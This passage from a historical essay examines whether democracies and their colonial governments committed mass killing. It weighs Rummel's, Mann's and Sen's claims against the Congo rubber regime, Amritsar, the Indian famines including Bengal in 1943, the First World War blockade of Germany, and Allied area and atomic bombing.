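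Mann's broader comparison is also weak evidence about murder. In an interview with The Big Q, he said that settlement wiped out about 97 per cent of Native Americans in the United States and 95 per cent of the Indigenous population in Australia, and that the death rate was lower under stronger, more authoritarian imperial governments such as Spain's. But these percentages include deaths from disease, which in California far outnumbered killings. Spanish colonists also often wanted Indigenous people as workers, while graziers in Queensland wanted them off the land. Self-government and demand for empty land therefore tended to go together, and Mann's comparison does not separate their effects.

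Martin Shaw (2006), in *Review of Mann, The Dark Side of Democracy*, argues that Mann neglects war. Settlers were armed almost everywhere and often fought Indigenous peoples, so Shaw thinks military power explains more of the killing than political ideals do. The historian William Rubinstein, in *Murderous moves or fair measures?*, objects that genuine democracies are largely and increasingly immune to extreme ethnic hatred. Mann largely agrees about the present. He holds that stable democracies with constitutional guarantees for minorities are the least likely to commit murderous cleansing, but that most of them did their cleansing earlier.

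Mann says that a regime carrying out murderous cleansing is never democratic, since that would be a contradiction in terms. Taken literally, this would mean that California was not a democracy while its elected legislature was funding the militias, and Mann would lose his strongest case. It is more accurate to say that California was a democracy for some of the people it governed. On that reading Mann's thesis and Rummel's are compatible, because the elections that protected voters also gave them control of a government that could be used against everyone else.

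### Rubber in the Congo

Forced labour killed people whose work the rulers needed. King Leopold's Congo Free State (1885–1908) became valuable after the invention of the inflatable tyre in 1887 created a huge demand for rubber. The Congo's rubber grew wild in the rainforest, so Leopold's agents needed many people to gather it.

In *Author Hochschild Recounts Lost History of Horror in the Belgian Congo*, Cox reports a talk in which the writer Adam Hochschild described how the system worked. Agents forced whole villages to collect rubber on pain of death. They took the women hostage and sent the men into the forest to gather a monthly quota. Many hostages starved, and many men worked themselves to death. People who fled usually died in the forest, and Leopold's army shot those who rebelled. With the men away and the women locked up, few people were left to grow food, and hungry people on the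 move were easy victims of epidemics such as sleeping sickness.

Hochschild puts the loss at about 10 million people, assuming that the population halved between 1880 and 1920, from about 20 million to about 10 million. But nobody had counted the Congolese in 1880, and the estimated loss depends almost entirely on how many there were. If 10 million remained in 1920, the loss was 1 million from a starting population of 11 million, or 20 million from a starting population of 30 million. Published estimates therefore run from about 1 million to well over 10 million, and this uncertainty carries over to Rummel's figure of 50 million for all colonies.

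The fall in population includes people who fled, children who were never born, and people who would have caught sleeping sickness under any government. Hostages who starved and workers driven to death were victims of democide, but no one recorded how many there were. *The Crime of the Congo* (2023) describes the killings as genocidal, exterminationist and the result of a highly lethal form of economic exploitation, and notes that historians still dispute whether they were genocide.

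Belgian men could vote, although richer and better-educated men had extra votes until after the First World War. Voters had no say over the Free State, but Rummel went too far in claiming that Belgium played no part in it. The Belgian parliament allowed the king to become the Free State's sovereign in 1885 and lent him money for it in 1890.

Foreigners did the most to expose the system. Edmund Morel, who worked for a British shipping line, noticed at the Antwerp docks that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and returned with soldiers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that the rubber came from slave labour, left his job and started an international campaign. A British consul, Roger Casement, reported on the abuses in 1904, and Leopold's own commission confirmed many of them the next year. Belgium annexed the colony in 1908.

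It is hard to say how much the exposure achieved. Hochschild credits Morel's movement, and Rummel credited supervision by the Belgian legislature. Some of Hochschild's critics think the violence ended because it had stopped being profitable. These changes came within a few years of each other, so their timing doesn't show which was responsible.

The French Congo is a harder case for defenders of democracy because it was not a king's private possession. France, which ruled it, was a parliamentary republic in which all adult men could vote. In 1899 it leased most of the territory to about forty companies, and Hochschild lists France among the powers that imitated Leopold's methods, with similarly grim results. In 1905 Parisians learned that two colonial officials had killed an African prisoner with dynamite on Bastille Day 1903. The government sent Pierre de Brazza, the explorer who had founded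 the colony, to investigate, and his mission found officials holding women hostage to make their villages deliver what was demanded. Brazza died on the way home. The government suppressed the mission's report and the Chamber of Deputies voted against publishing it, so French voters knew of a scandal involving two men but not of the system behind it.

### Massacre as a warning

At Amritsar, in the Punjab, the British Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer killed people mainly to frighten others. On 10 April 1919, after the authorities deported two local leaders, rioters killed five Europeans. Dyer took command of the city and banned public meetings. On 13 April thousands of people gathered in the Jallianwala Bagh, a walled open space with few exits. Many had probably not heard of the ban. Dyer brought in fifty riflemen and ordered them to fire without warning. They fired 1,650 rounds in about ten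 minutes, aiming where the crowd was thickest, and left the wounded where they lay.

The official count was 379 dead. An inquiry by the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, estimated about 1,000. The authorities began their count months later by asking families to come forward, and many had reason to fear admitting that a relative had attended a banned meeting.

British men over 21 and most women over 30 could vote by then, but censorship in the Punjab kept the details of the shooting from them. The details came out in December 1919, when newspapers reported Dyer's evidence to the Hunter Committee, an official inquiry chaired by a Scottish judge. Dyer said he had wanted to produce a moral effect throughout the Punjab, and that he would have used the machine guns on his armoured cars if the entrance had been wide enough. The committee's British majority and Indian minority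 both condemned the shooting, and the Indian members also condemned the martial law that followed.

The army removed Dyer from his command, but no court tried him. In July 1920 Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State for War, told the House of Commons that the massacre was "a monstrous event", and the Commons upheld the government's decision. The unelected House of Lords then voted 129 to 86 to deplore the way Dyer had been treated. The *Morning Post* newspaper raised about £26,000 for him from readers, many of them British residents of India.

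This was a better response than the Native Police's killings in Queensland ever received. An independent inquiry published what had happened, and the elected chamber refused to excuse it. The split also fits Mann's argument, because many of the British living among the colonised population sided with Dyer while ministers in London did not. But the inquiry and Parliament acted only after the killings. Dyer was already planning to fire when he reached the Bagh, and the prospect of answering to Parliament did not stop him.

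France responded less openly to two larger massacres. On 8 May 1945, the day Germany's surrender took effect, police fired on nationalist demonstrators in the Algerian town of Sétif. Algerians then killed about a hundred Europeans in the area, and French forces and settler militias took revenge on whole districts. Estimates of the Algerian dead range from just over 1,000, the early official figure, to 45,000, the figure Algerian nationalists adopted. France had a provisional government and had not yet elected a national assembly, though it had held local elections that spring, in which women voted for the first time. The authorities sent a commission of inquiry and recalled it almost at once.

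When the Madagascar revolt began in March 1947, France again had an elected parliament, and three Malagasy deputies sat in its National Assembly. French troops took more than a year to suppress the revolt, and many of the victims died of hunger and disease after fleeing into the forest. Easterly and his colleagues give a range of 10,000 to 80,000 deaths, which reflects a dispute between French officials, whose first estimates were near the top of the range and whose later count was near the bottom. The Assembly lifted the three deputies' immunity, and a colonial court convicted them of organising the revolt and sentenced two of them to death, though the French president commuted the sentences.

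## Famine under colonial governments

The economist Amartya Sen claims that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen 1999) lists places that did have famines, including China, where nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961, and Ireland and India "under alien rule". Britain ruled both Ireland and India, and it had an elected parliament and independent newspapers when they starved. Sen's claim concerns only how the hungry people themselves are governed, so it allows for a democracy that lets millions of its colonial subjects die. *Insurance Against Famine* (Sen 1998) lists colonies alongside ancient kingdoms and modern dictatorships.

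### Why elections and newspapers should prevent famine

Sen's explanation starts from his theory that people starve when their entitlement does not include enough food. A person's entitlement is everything they can grow, buy or claim from the state with what they have, such as land, savings or the ability to work. Suppose a labourer's daily wage buys three kilograms of rice, enough for her family. If the price triples and her wage does not change, she can buy only one kilogram, and the family goes hungry even if the harvest was normal and the shops are full.

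On this theory a food shortage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a famine. A government can prevent famine by restoring incomes, for example by hiring people to build roads, and Sen thinks this is easy for any government that seriously tries. Whether a government tries depends on its incentives, and elections, opposition parties and a critical press give it a strong reason to prevent starvation. China's government kept its disastrous farm policies for three years because nobody could publicly criticize them.

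The economist Tamoghna Halder, in Developing Economics' *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (2023), mentions a Marxist objection that the theory does not explain how people became so vulnerable. It can explain why Irish labourers starved when the potato crop failed, but not why they had come to depend on potatoes.

### Bengal in 1943

The famine that Sen saw as a child in Bengal, a province of British India, is the main case for his theory. In early 1942 Japan conquered Burma, which had exported rice to India. Other regions that had relied on this rice began to compete for Bengal's.

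The British feared that Japan would invade Bengal next, so they tried to remove anything an invading army could use. Officials removed rice from coastal districts and took or destroyed about 45,000 boats, which were most of the boats that could carry more than ten people. Traders had used these boats to carry rice, and fishermen and boatmen had earned their living from them. Meanwhile, other provinces stopped grain from leaving, so Bengal could not easily buy from them. In October 1942 a cyclone hit the coast, and a fungus damaged the winter rice crop, which would normally have fed most of the province in 1943.

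The government of India also raised prices by creating money to pay for Britain's war. Officials and large employers in Calcutta bought rice at any price for workers they considered essential. The price of rice in the city more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind.

Sen calculated in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the rice available in Bengal in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and above the level of 1941, when there was no famine. According to Newsinger's summary in *The Famished Raj*, Sen concluded that the chief cause was rising prices rather than a shortage of rice. *Toxic famine research and how it suppresses its critics* (Bowbrick, 2020) says that economists and statisticians have repeatedly refuted this, and accuses Sen of misrepresenting the evidence. The official crop figures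 were poor, and critics think a fungus destroyed much more rice than they show. If so, giving people money would not have been enough without also bringing in more food.

*Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019), by a team led by Vimal Mishra, reconstructed soil moisture and compared it with six major famines. It linked drought to five of them, but not to the Bengal famine of 1943. Mishra blamed "complete policy failure", according to Al Jazeera's *Churchill's policies to blame for 1943 Bengal famine* (2019), which also reports that the region had above-normal rain between June and September 1943. These findings rule out drought as the cause but not a shortage of rice, because soil moisture does not measure damage from a cyclone or a fungus, and the rain of mid-1943 came too late to affect the crop harvested the previous winter.

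Estimates of deaths in Bengal run from 800,000 to 3.8 million. The official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million, and many historians now accept 2 to 3 million. Rummel, in *Democratic Peace Q&A*, gives 1.5 to 4.5 million and considers 3 million most likely. Most victims died of malaria and other diseases, which spread easily among starving people who had left home to look for food. These diseases kept killing people in 1944, after the price of rice had fallen.

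### Churchill and the ships

Sen and his critics disagree about the cause, but both accounts imply that imported grain would have saved lives, either by replacing lost rice or by lowering the price of rice. The War Cabinet in London, which controlled merchant shipping, decided whether to send it. In January 1943 the prime minister, Winston Churchill, moved most of the merchant ships in the Indian Ocean to the Atlantic to supply Britain. That summer the government of India asked for 500,000 tons of grain, and in August the Cabinet offered a fraction of it, largely barley from Iraq. The full 500,000 tons would have given three million people a pound of grain a day for a year.

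The journalist Madhusree Mukerjee argues in *Churchill's Secret War* (2010) that Churchill and his Cabinet ignored the suffering in Bengal and made the famine worse. Her strongest evidence comes from the diary of Leopold Amery, the minister responsible for India. Amery recorded Churchill's view that starvation mattered less among Bengalis, who were underfed anyway, than among Greeks.

Churchill's defenders answer that ships were scarce, that Japan threatened the Bay of Bengal, and that he asked President Roosevelt for American ships in April 1944 and was refused. This is a reasonable defence of the decisions of early 1943, when German submarines were inflicting heavy losses on Allied shipping in the Atlantic. It is weaker for that autumn, when the danger in the Atlantic had receded and Britain was building up its own food stocks.

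The economic historian Tirthankar Roy places most of the blame on the government of Bengal, whose ministers were slow to act. Bengal was not a pure dictatorship, since it had an elected assembly. But only a minority of adults could vote, the British governor had forced the province's premier out of office in March 1943, and the ministers had no control over shipping or the currency. The people who could have sent grain answered to voters in Britain, where the government had postponed general elections until the war ended.

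Newspapers had some effect. On 22 August 1943 *The Statesman*, a British-owned paper in Calcutta, published photographs of people starving in the city, and newspapers abroad picked them up. A new viceroy, Archibald Wavell, arrived in October and ordered the army to distribute food. By then the famine had been killing people for months. According to ThePrint, Sen argues that officials could not have gone on thinking as they did if they had faced public criticism and pressure from a parliament.

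The government did not want an inquiry afterwards. Amery thought one would be "disastrous", and wanted any inquiry to study food supply and population growth rather than how India had paid for the war. The commission appointed in 1944 declined to blame the British government.

### The famines of the 1870s and 1890s

India's earlier famines followed severe droughts, and historians disagree about how many of the deaths were due to the weather. The writer Mike Davis argued in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) that British indifference turned droughts into mass death. He estimated that 12 to 29 million Indians died in the famines of 1876 to 1879 and 1896 to 1902.

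Sir Richard Temple's conduct is central to Davis's case. When the harvest failed in Bihar in 1874, Temple imported rice from Burma and handed out relief generously. Few people died, and his superiors criticised the expense. In 1877 the government sent him to the Deccan, the dry plateau of southern India, where he cut the ration for people doing heavy labour on relief works to a pound of grain a day. The sanitary commissioner of Madras, William Cornish, protested that nobody could live on this while working, and the government raised the ration after a few months.

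Roy, in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, replies that geography caused these famines. He says that rainfall was 30 per cent below normal in 1877, the driest year between 1871 and 1978, and about 25 per cent below normal in 1896 and 1899. He adds that the Deccan has no rivers fed by Himalayan snow, so people drank infected water and died of cholera. Roy also argues that a theory of these famines must explain why they stopped after 1900 although droughts continued. Davis's theory would require British apathy to have ended at about that time, which Roy thinks nobody can show. Roy credits the end of the famines to the railways, which moved food to where it was scarce, and to wells, canals, cholera control and the famine codes, relief instructions that the government drew up in the 1880s.

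Halder answers that districts with similar droughts had very different death rates, depending on relief, grain exports, railways and the attitude of local officials. He also thinks official reports do show that administrators who agreed with Thomas Malthus that famine was a natural check on population gradually lost influence to others who still favoured free markets but wanted to save lives.

Roy and Halder also disagree about the effect of India's grain exports during famines. Roy cites Martin Ravallion's finding that exports fell after bad harvests, so trade steadied the food supply instead of draining it. Halder points out that Ravallion thought this effect was too small and slow to give much relief in the short run.

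In a further reply, *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023), Roy says the dispute is about method rather than facts. This is partly true, since both sides can be right about the famines of 1877 and the 1890s. Drought explains when and where they began, and policy affected how many people died. Temple's relief in Bihar shows the government could save people if it was willing to pay. The Deccan drought covered a larger area and would have been harder to relieve, but this doesn't explain why Temple cut the ration of people who had already reached the relief works.

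Sen writes that famines "disappeared suddenly" when India became a democracy, but the Bengal famine of 1943 was the only major one in the last four decades of British rule. Mishra's team identified five major droughts that did not lead to famine, and two of them began before independence in 1947. So a government that Indians could not vote out had learned to prevent most famines. In Bengal it did not formally declare a famine; a declaration would have obliged it to follow its own famine codes.

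### How many deaths were excess?

The largest estimate of the death toll of British rule in India comes from *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (2023), by the social scientist Dylan Sullivan and the anthropologist Jason Hickel. They estimated excess deaths by subtracting a normal death rate from India's actual rate in each decade and multiplying the difference by the population. They made one estimate using India's own rate in the 1880s as normal and another using England's rate in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

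| Decade | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Excess over India's 1880s rate (37.2) | Excess over England's early modern rate (27.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | none, by definition | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | 50 million | 165 million |

The choice of baseline death rate accounts for 115 million of the 165 million deaths. India had somewhat fewer than 300 million people, so lowering the baseline by ten deaths per thousand people adds almost three million deaths a year for forty years. The same two authors wrote an Al Jazeera article headlined *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*, a figure roughly midway between the totals of 50 million and 165 million.

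The English baseline is hard to defend. Sullivan and Hickel chose it because the economist Robert Allen had suggested that Indian and western European living standards were similar in the sixteenth century. Roy objects that the early wage records come almost entirely from northern India and contain little information about who earned the wages or for what work. Halder replies that usable long-term wage data exist for the south too. But even if wages were similar, England did not have India's malaria, cholera or monsoon, so there is no good reason to think England's death rate was ever normal in India.

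The Indian baseline, the death rate of the 1880s, is more cautious. It may be too low, because the decade had no major famine and the famine of 1876 to 1878 had already killed many of the weakest people. Sullivan and Hickel believe the death rate was already high after more than a century of colonial rule, which would make the baseline too high.

Neither total separates the deaths that British policy caused from the rest. Studies cited in *Death and the Modern Empire* (2019) put India's excess deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic at 11 to 14 million, more than half of the 21 million in the cautious estimate for 1911 to 1920. Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, collects the records of cholera and plague, which also killed huge numbers of people in these decades. Sullivan and Hickel, in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, argue that hunger made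 the influenza deadlier, and cite Davis's view that British grain requisitions were to blame. Hunger probably raised the toll, but influenza also killed tens of millions of people outside India.

A better answer to Roy's claim that the north escaped is that the death rate in northern India rose from 41.2 per thousand in the 1890s to 47.6 in the 1900s, and was higher than in the south. Drought in the Deccan cannot explain this. Still, "killed" is the wrong word for most of these deaths, because although some people died from decisions that officials could have made differently, many others died of diseases that no government of the time could control.

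### Famine and hunger after independence

The 1966 drought in Bihar tested Sen's theory, because the state had an elected government and independent India had a free press. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) uses the case to challenge Sen, arguing that his theory relies partly on assumptions about human motivation. The authorities were slow to call the crisis a famine. Voters removed the ruling Congress party from power in the state in early 1967, and the new government declared a famine that April. India also relied on American wheat, which President Johnson released in small instalments to put pressure on Indian policy. The official count of starvation deaths was in the low thousands, far below the tolls of the colonial famines. Elections may therefore have helped by replacing a slow government, rather than by frightening it into acting early, as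 Sen's theory predicts.

Maharashtra, in western India, is a better example for Sen. It suffered a severe drought in the early 1970s, and by May 1973 the state was employing nearly five million people on relief works. They built roads and dug wells for wages, and traders brought in food for them to buy. The idea of relief works came from the colonial famine codes, but now labourers could vote, and they marched in protest when the work was late or the pay was short. Some demographers still think that over 100,000 more people died than in normal years, so Sen's claim partly depends on what he means by a "substantial" famine.

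A more serious objection is that democracy prevents famine but not everyday hunger. Sen himself made this point with the economist Jean Drèze, in a passage that Sullivan and Hickel quote. Sen and Drèze wrote that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that every eight years or so it caused as many extra deaths as the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961. Newspapers report mass starvation, which embarrasses ministers, but they don't report it when a child weakened by years of poor food dies of diarrhoea. Sen calls famine the easiest case for showing what democracy does, and he doesn't claim that democracy works as well against poverty.

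It is more sensible to ask which deaths a government knew about and could have prevented than to count every death above another country's rate as a killing. Drèze and Sen's comparison also uses another country's rate as its baseline, so anyone who counts every death above England's rate as a British killing would have to count every death above China's rate as a killing by independent India.

### When neglect is killing

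Rummel did not count the Bengal famine as democide. He accepted that the British had worsened it by taking food for their Burma campaign and storing it in case of invasion, but said they had not intended the famine and took steps against it once it began. He had treated Mao's famine the same way, and warned that counting Bengal's famine would mean counting China's too.

But Rummel's definition of democide also covers reckless disregard for life, including withholding aid from famine victims. He later reclassified China's famine as democide on this basis, after deciding that Mao had known people were starving and had not cared.

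By the same standard, the British decisions about Bengal in 1942 and 1943 should be judged separately. In 1942 officials removed boats and rice to stop an invasion. This was harsh and badly planned, but few people foresaw a famine on this scale, so it was negligence at worst. By August 1943 the Cabinet had the viceroy's requests for grain and the press had photographs of the famine. Ministers knew that people were dying and that grain would help, but they sent much less than the government of India had asked for. Whether this was reckless depends on how badly they needed the ships elsewhere. If Mukerjee is right that much of the shipping went to build up reserves for Britain, the deaths that more grain would have prevented were democide. Nobody can say how many there were, because disease caused most of the deaths and grain takes months to arrive. Counting all of Rummel's 3 million Bengal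 deaths would raise his original total for killing by democracies from about 1.7 million to 4.7 million, but it would also blame the Cabinet for deaths it could not have prevented.

Temple's ration of 1877 is arguably a clearer case, although fewer deaths can be traced to it. Britain was not fighting for survival, a medical official had warned the government about the ration's effects, and Temple had shown three years earlier that he knew how to feed people. He set the ration low to save money and to discourage dependence on the state. Rummel's count begins in 1900, so it leaves these deaths out.

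## Bombing and blockade of civilians in wars between states

In Bengal, British ministers sent too little food to people they governed. During the First World War, Britain and its allies deliberately kept food from German civilians because hunger might help to win the war. In the Second World War, British and American bombers burned German and Japanese cities, partly because that too might help to win the war. Both governments had earlier promised to spare civilians or condemned other states for attacking them, and both gradually gave up that position.

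### The blockade of Germany

According to *Naval Blockade (of Germany)* (Kramer 2020), the British government expected before 1914 that its main weapon against Germany would be economic pressure rather than a large army. When war began, British and French warships closed the sea routes from the English Channel to Norway. They could legally seize contraband, goods that would help the enemy fight. Britain's first list always counted arms and explosives as contraband, but food and fuel only if they were going to the armed forces. In autumn 1914 the government expressly did not intend to starve German civilians.

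In February 1915 Germany declared the seas around Britain a war zone and began sinking merchant ships without warning. On 11 March the British government responded by ordering a stop to all goods, including food, entering or leaving Germany. The Allies avoided calling this a blockade in public because a legal blockade required ships to patrol outside the enemy's ports, which Britain did not attempt. Mary Elisabeth Cox, in *The blockade in the first World War*, considers the British measures legal. She adds that some people found them embarrassing after the 1909 Declaration of London, an agreement on naval warfare that would have protected most food shipments. Britain had signed the declaration but never ratified it.

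The British public knew about the blockade. Newspapers campaigned to make it more ruthless, and in March 1917 Lord Robert Cecil, the Minister for the Blockade, assured the House of Commons that no substantial quantity of goods had reached Germany by sea for months. The United States had protested as a neutral, but it joined the blockade after entering the war that April. Rummel counted the blockade as democide, and it is a clear exception to his claim that democracies always hide their killing of foreigners.

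It is less clear how much hunger the blockade caused. Before the war, Germany had imported only about a fifth of its calories, though 42 per cent of its fats. Kramer blames much of the shortage on Germany itself. Two-thirds of the men who worked in farming joined the army, which also took the horses. Price controls encouraged farmers to hide food or sell it illegally. In the "turnip winter" of 1916–17, people in the cities ate swedes while some farmers fed potatoes to their livestock. Germany had also gone to war with its own suppliers, such as Russia, and no state is obliged to sell food to an enemy. Kramer estimates that domestic causes probably mattered more than external ones, and that Allied economic warfare caused at most half of the external loss. If so, the Allies caused less than a quarter of the fall in food supply.

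In December 1918 German health officials blamed the blockade for about 763,000 civilian deaths. *Britain's Hunger Blockade of Germany, 1914-1919* (Cundy, 2015) points out that even the British official history gave more than 750,000. A 1928 German study reduced the figure to 424,000. According to *Blockade of Germany (1914–1919)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, a 1940 study for the Carnegie Endowment reached more than 600,000 by adding about 200,000 influenza deaths to the 424,000. As in India, the total depends heavily on whether one attributes influenza deaths to hunger.

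The Allies may have caused a larger share of these deaths than of the food shortage, because people already on short rations can die from losing a little more food. German mismanagement reduces the number of deaths the Allies were responsible for, but it does not change their aim. By 1917 British officials were describing the policy as "starving Germany".

The armistice of November 1918 removed much of the military excuse for the blockade, but the Allies kept it in place to prevent Germany from resuming the war. They let relief supplies in from March 1919 and lifted the blockade only in July, after Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles. Perhaps 100,000 more people died in those months. Kramer again assigns some of the blame to the German authorities, since the army held 1.5 million tons of food while working-class families in the cities went hungry. Still, the Allies withheld food for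 four months from civilians whose army had stopped fighting, and this part of the blockade comes closest to Rummel's test of reckless disregard for life.

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) argues that states adopt a strategy of targeting civilians, or of attacking without distinguishing them from soldiers, when long wars of attrition make governments desperate to win and to save their own soldiers. Its case study is Britain's blockade. The timing partly supports this theory, because Britain stopped exempting food once hopes of a quick victory had gone. But British planners had been preparing for economic warfare since 1905, long before Britain was desperate.

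The historian Hew Strachan (2008), in *Victims of War*, thinks that democracies have targeted civilians partly because they believe that the people can remove tyrants. British propaganda distinguished the German people from the Kaiser, and the blockade's planners hoped that hungry people would overthrow him. Many on the Allied side concluded that hunger had caused the German revolution of 1918 and so ended the war. Kramer and Strachan argue instead that the German high command sought an armistice because it was losing on the battlefield. But the Allies remembered 1918 as proof that civilians could be made to give up, and hoped to achieve the same by bombing.

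### How Britain came to bomb cities

In September 1939 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the Commons that Britain would never deliberately attack women and children for the sake of terror. The Royal Air Force (RAF) began with daylight raids on military targets, but German fighters shot down so many bombers that it switched to night raids. After France fell in 1940, Britain had few other ways to attack Germany, so Churchill and his allies turned to bombing economic targets at night, hoping this would also damage German morale. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* points out that nobody quite knew what damaging morale meant or how it would help win the war, and that German bombing seemed to have strengthened British morale.

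Returning crews reported that they were hitting their targets. In 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, asked the economist David Bensusan-Butt to check these reports against 650 photographs from 100 raids in June and July. Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), a blog about the campaign, reports his finding that only one in five of the aircraft sent out came within five miles of the target. Among aircraft that recorded an attack, one in four came that close over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, the main industrial region. Five miles is a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

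Churchill was alarmed. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, answered that the weather had been poor and that Butt had examined only a tenth of the flights. But the RAF could not show that its bombers were accurate, so it sought both better navigation and a bigger target. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of enemy civilians, especially industrial workers. The next day Portal made sure that crews would aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories.

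The evidence for this policy was weak. In March 1942 Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, calculated that bombers could make a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. Two other government scientists, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought he had overestimated the destruction by a factor of five or six. Cherwell relied on a survey of the bombing of Hull and Birmingham, which found no collapse of morale in either city.

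Navigation remained poor. A history published by the Government of Canada describes a Bomber Command raid on Cologne in April 1942 in which 69 aircraft bombed using only a new radio aid called Gee. Some of the bombs fell as far as ten miles from the city. In a later raid on Berlin, only 5 of the 468 photographs that analysts could plot showed bombs within three miles of the aiming point, yet the raid destroyed more than 2,000 houses, since bombs that missed by miles could still hit homes in a large city.

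Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February 1942, sent his crews to destroy Hamburg in late July 1943. They dropped strips of foil that blinded German radar. On the night of 27 July thousands of fires merged into a firestorm, and the raids killed about 40,000 people. In the same week American crews attacked Hamburg's shipyards by day.

Ministers kept telling Parliament that the RAF was aiming at military targets. In October 1943 Harris asked the Air Ministry to say openly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German workers, and it refused. Official secrecy hid the government's intention, which mattered legally and morally, but the public could see the results because newspapers printed photographs of the ruined cities. In February 1944 George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, condemned the bombing in the House of Lords. In March 1945, after the destruction of Dresden,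 Churchill wrote a private note questioning the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". He withdrew it when Portal objected.

### Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki

In 1939 President Roosevelt condemned the Soviet bombing of Helsinki. American air commanders entered the war intending to bomb specific factories by day, but Rummel says British pressure and heavy losses led them to make area attacks on Germany.

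In Japan, precision bombing failed because the B-29 bombers flew very high, and wind and cloud made their bombing inaccurate. In January 1945 Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, gave command of the campaign to General Curtis LeMay. After several more weeks of poor results, LeMay sent the bombers in low, at night, loaded with incendiaries. The tactics were his, but planners in Washington had already studied how to burn Japanese cities, and the army had tested incendiaries on replica Japanese houses in Utah. On the night of 9 March 1945 his crews burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo and killed some 80,000 to 100,000 people. They later burned more than sixty other cities.

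American newspapers reported the destruction at once. Air force officers justified it by saying that Japanese industry was scattered among workers' homes. That was partly true, but bombing on that basis made everyone who lived near a workshop a target. In June the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told President Truman that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities, but he did not stop the raids. In the same conversation with Truman, he worried that the air force might leave no intact city on which to demonstrate the atomic bomb.

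The atomic bomb was secret even from most of Congress. On 31 May 1945 a committee that Stimson chaired agreed that the best target would be an important war plant surrounded by workers' houses. Truman approved the bomb's use, and an order of 25 July allowed the air force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The attacks on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August had killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of the year. Truman told Americans on the radio that Hiroshima was a military base, chosen to avoid killing civilians as far as possible. The city did contain an army headquarters, but the crew aimed at a bridge near its centre. On 10 August Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. He told his cabinet that he disliked killing "all those kids". The restraint came from one official who had learned what the bomb did, before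 voters had any say.

Rummel reached his figure of 337,000 murders in Japan by combining estimates of everyone killed in the bombing, including the atomic attacks, and subtracting 10 per cent for precision raids. This implies a starting total of about 374,000. He thought the right deduction could also be 5 or 15 per cent, which would give about 356,000 or 318,000. Most of the uncertainty therefore lies in the overall toll.

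For Germany, Rummel also had to separate American from British killing. He started from a range of 300,000 to 600,000 deaths from all bombing and divided the deaths from area raids in proportion to the weight of bombs each air force dropped on urban areas. He estimated that the Americans murdered 32,000 people, with a minimum of 16,000. The method assumes that a ton of American bombs killed as many people as a ton of British bombs, and it depends on how the air forces classified their raids. American crews often bombed through cloud by radar and recorded a railway yard as the target, although they could hardly aim at anything smaller than a district. If Rummel had counted such raids as area bombing, his figure would be higher.

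### Did the bombing shorten the war?

Whether the bombing shortened the war matters to anyone who thinks killing civilians can be the lesser evil, but it does not affect Rummel's count.

German arms production kept rising until the summer of 1944, more than two years into the area bombing. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's study of the results, attributed the greatest damage to attacks on oil plants and transport. Defenders of area bombing reply that production would otherwise have risen faster. The historian Adam Tooze argues that the RAF's attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped arms production growing for months. The raids also forced Germany to keep fighters and anti-aircraft guns at home that its armies needed elsewhere. These effects probably helped to shorten the war, but they came from damaging industry and drawing off weapons. The Germans did not rise against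 Hitler, although the planners had predicted that civilians would lose the will to fight.

The Survey concluded that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November, even without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Its critics doubt that anyone could know this. Emperor Hirohito mentioned the new bomb when he announced the surrender, and every further month of war would have killed many people in China and South-East Asia as well as in Japan. But the Soviet Union declared war on 8 August, which ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would negotiate a peace. The two atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion came within four days, so their effects are hard to separate. Nagasaki is harder to defend than Hiroshima because Japan's leaders had only three days to react to the first bomb.

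### Korea and the change in the law

In the Korean War the United States again moved from restraint to burning cities, this time within months. In the summer of 1950 Washington rejected proposals to firebomb North Korean cities and told the air force to attack military targets. After Chinese troops entered the war that autumn, General Douglas MacArthur ordered the destruction of every factory, city and village between the front and the Chinese border. The air force kept describing the burned towns as military targets. LeMay later claimed that the war had killed a fifth of North Korea's population, but there is no reliable count, and no one has separated the bombing's victims from those of hunger and disease. This fits Downes's theory, because commanders dropped the limits when they began to lose.

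The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits much of what the Allies had done. It forbids area bombardment, starving civilians as a method of warfare, and attacks that commanders expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. A blockade like the one in 1915 would now face a serious legal challenge. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined, though both accept some of its rules as binding on everyone. The 1998 Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), made starving civilians a war crime in wars between states.

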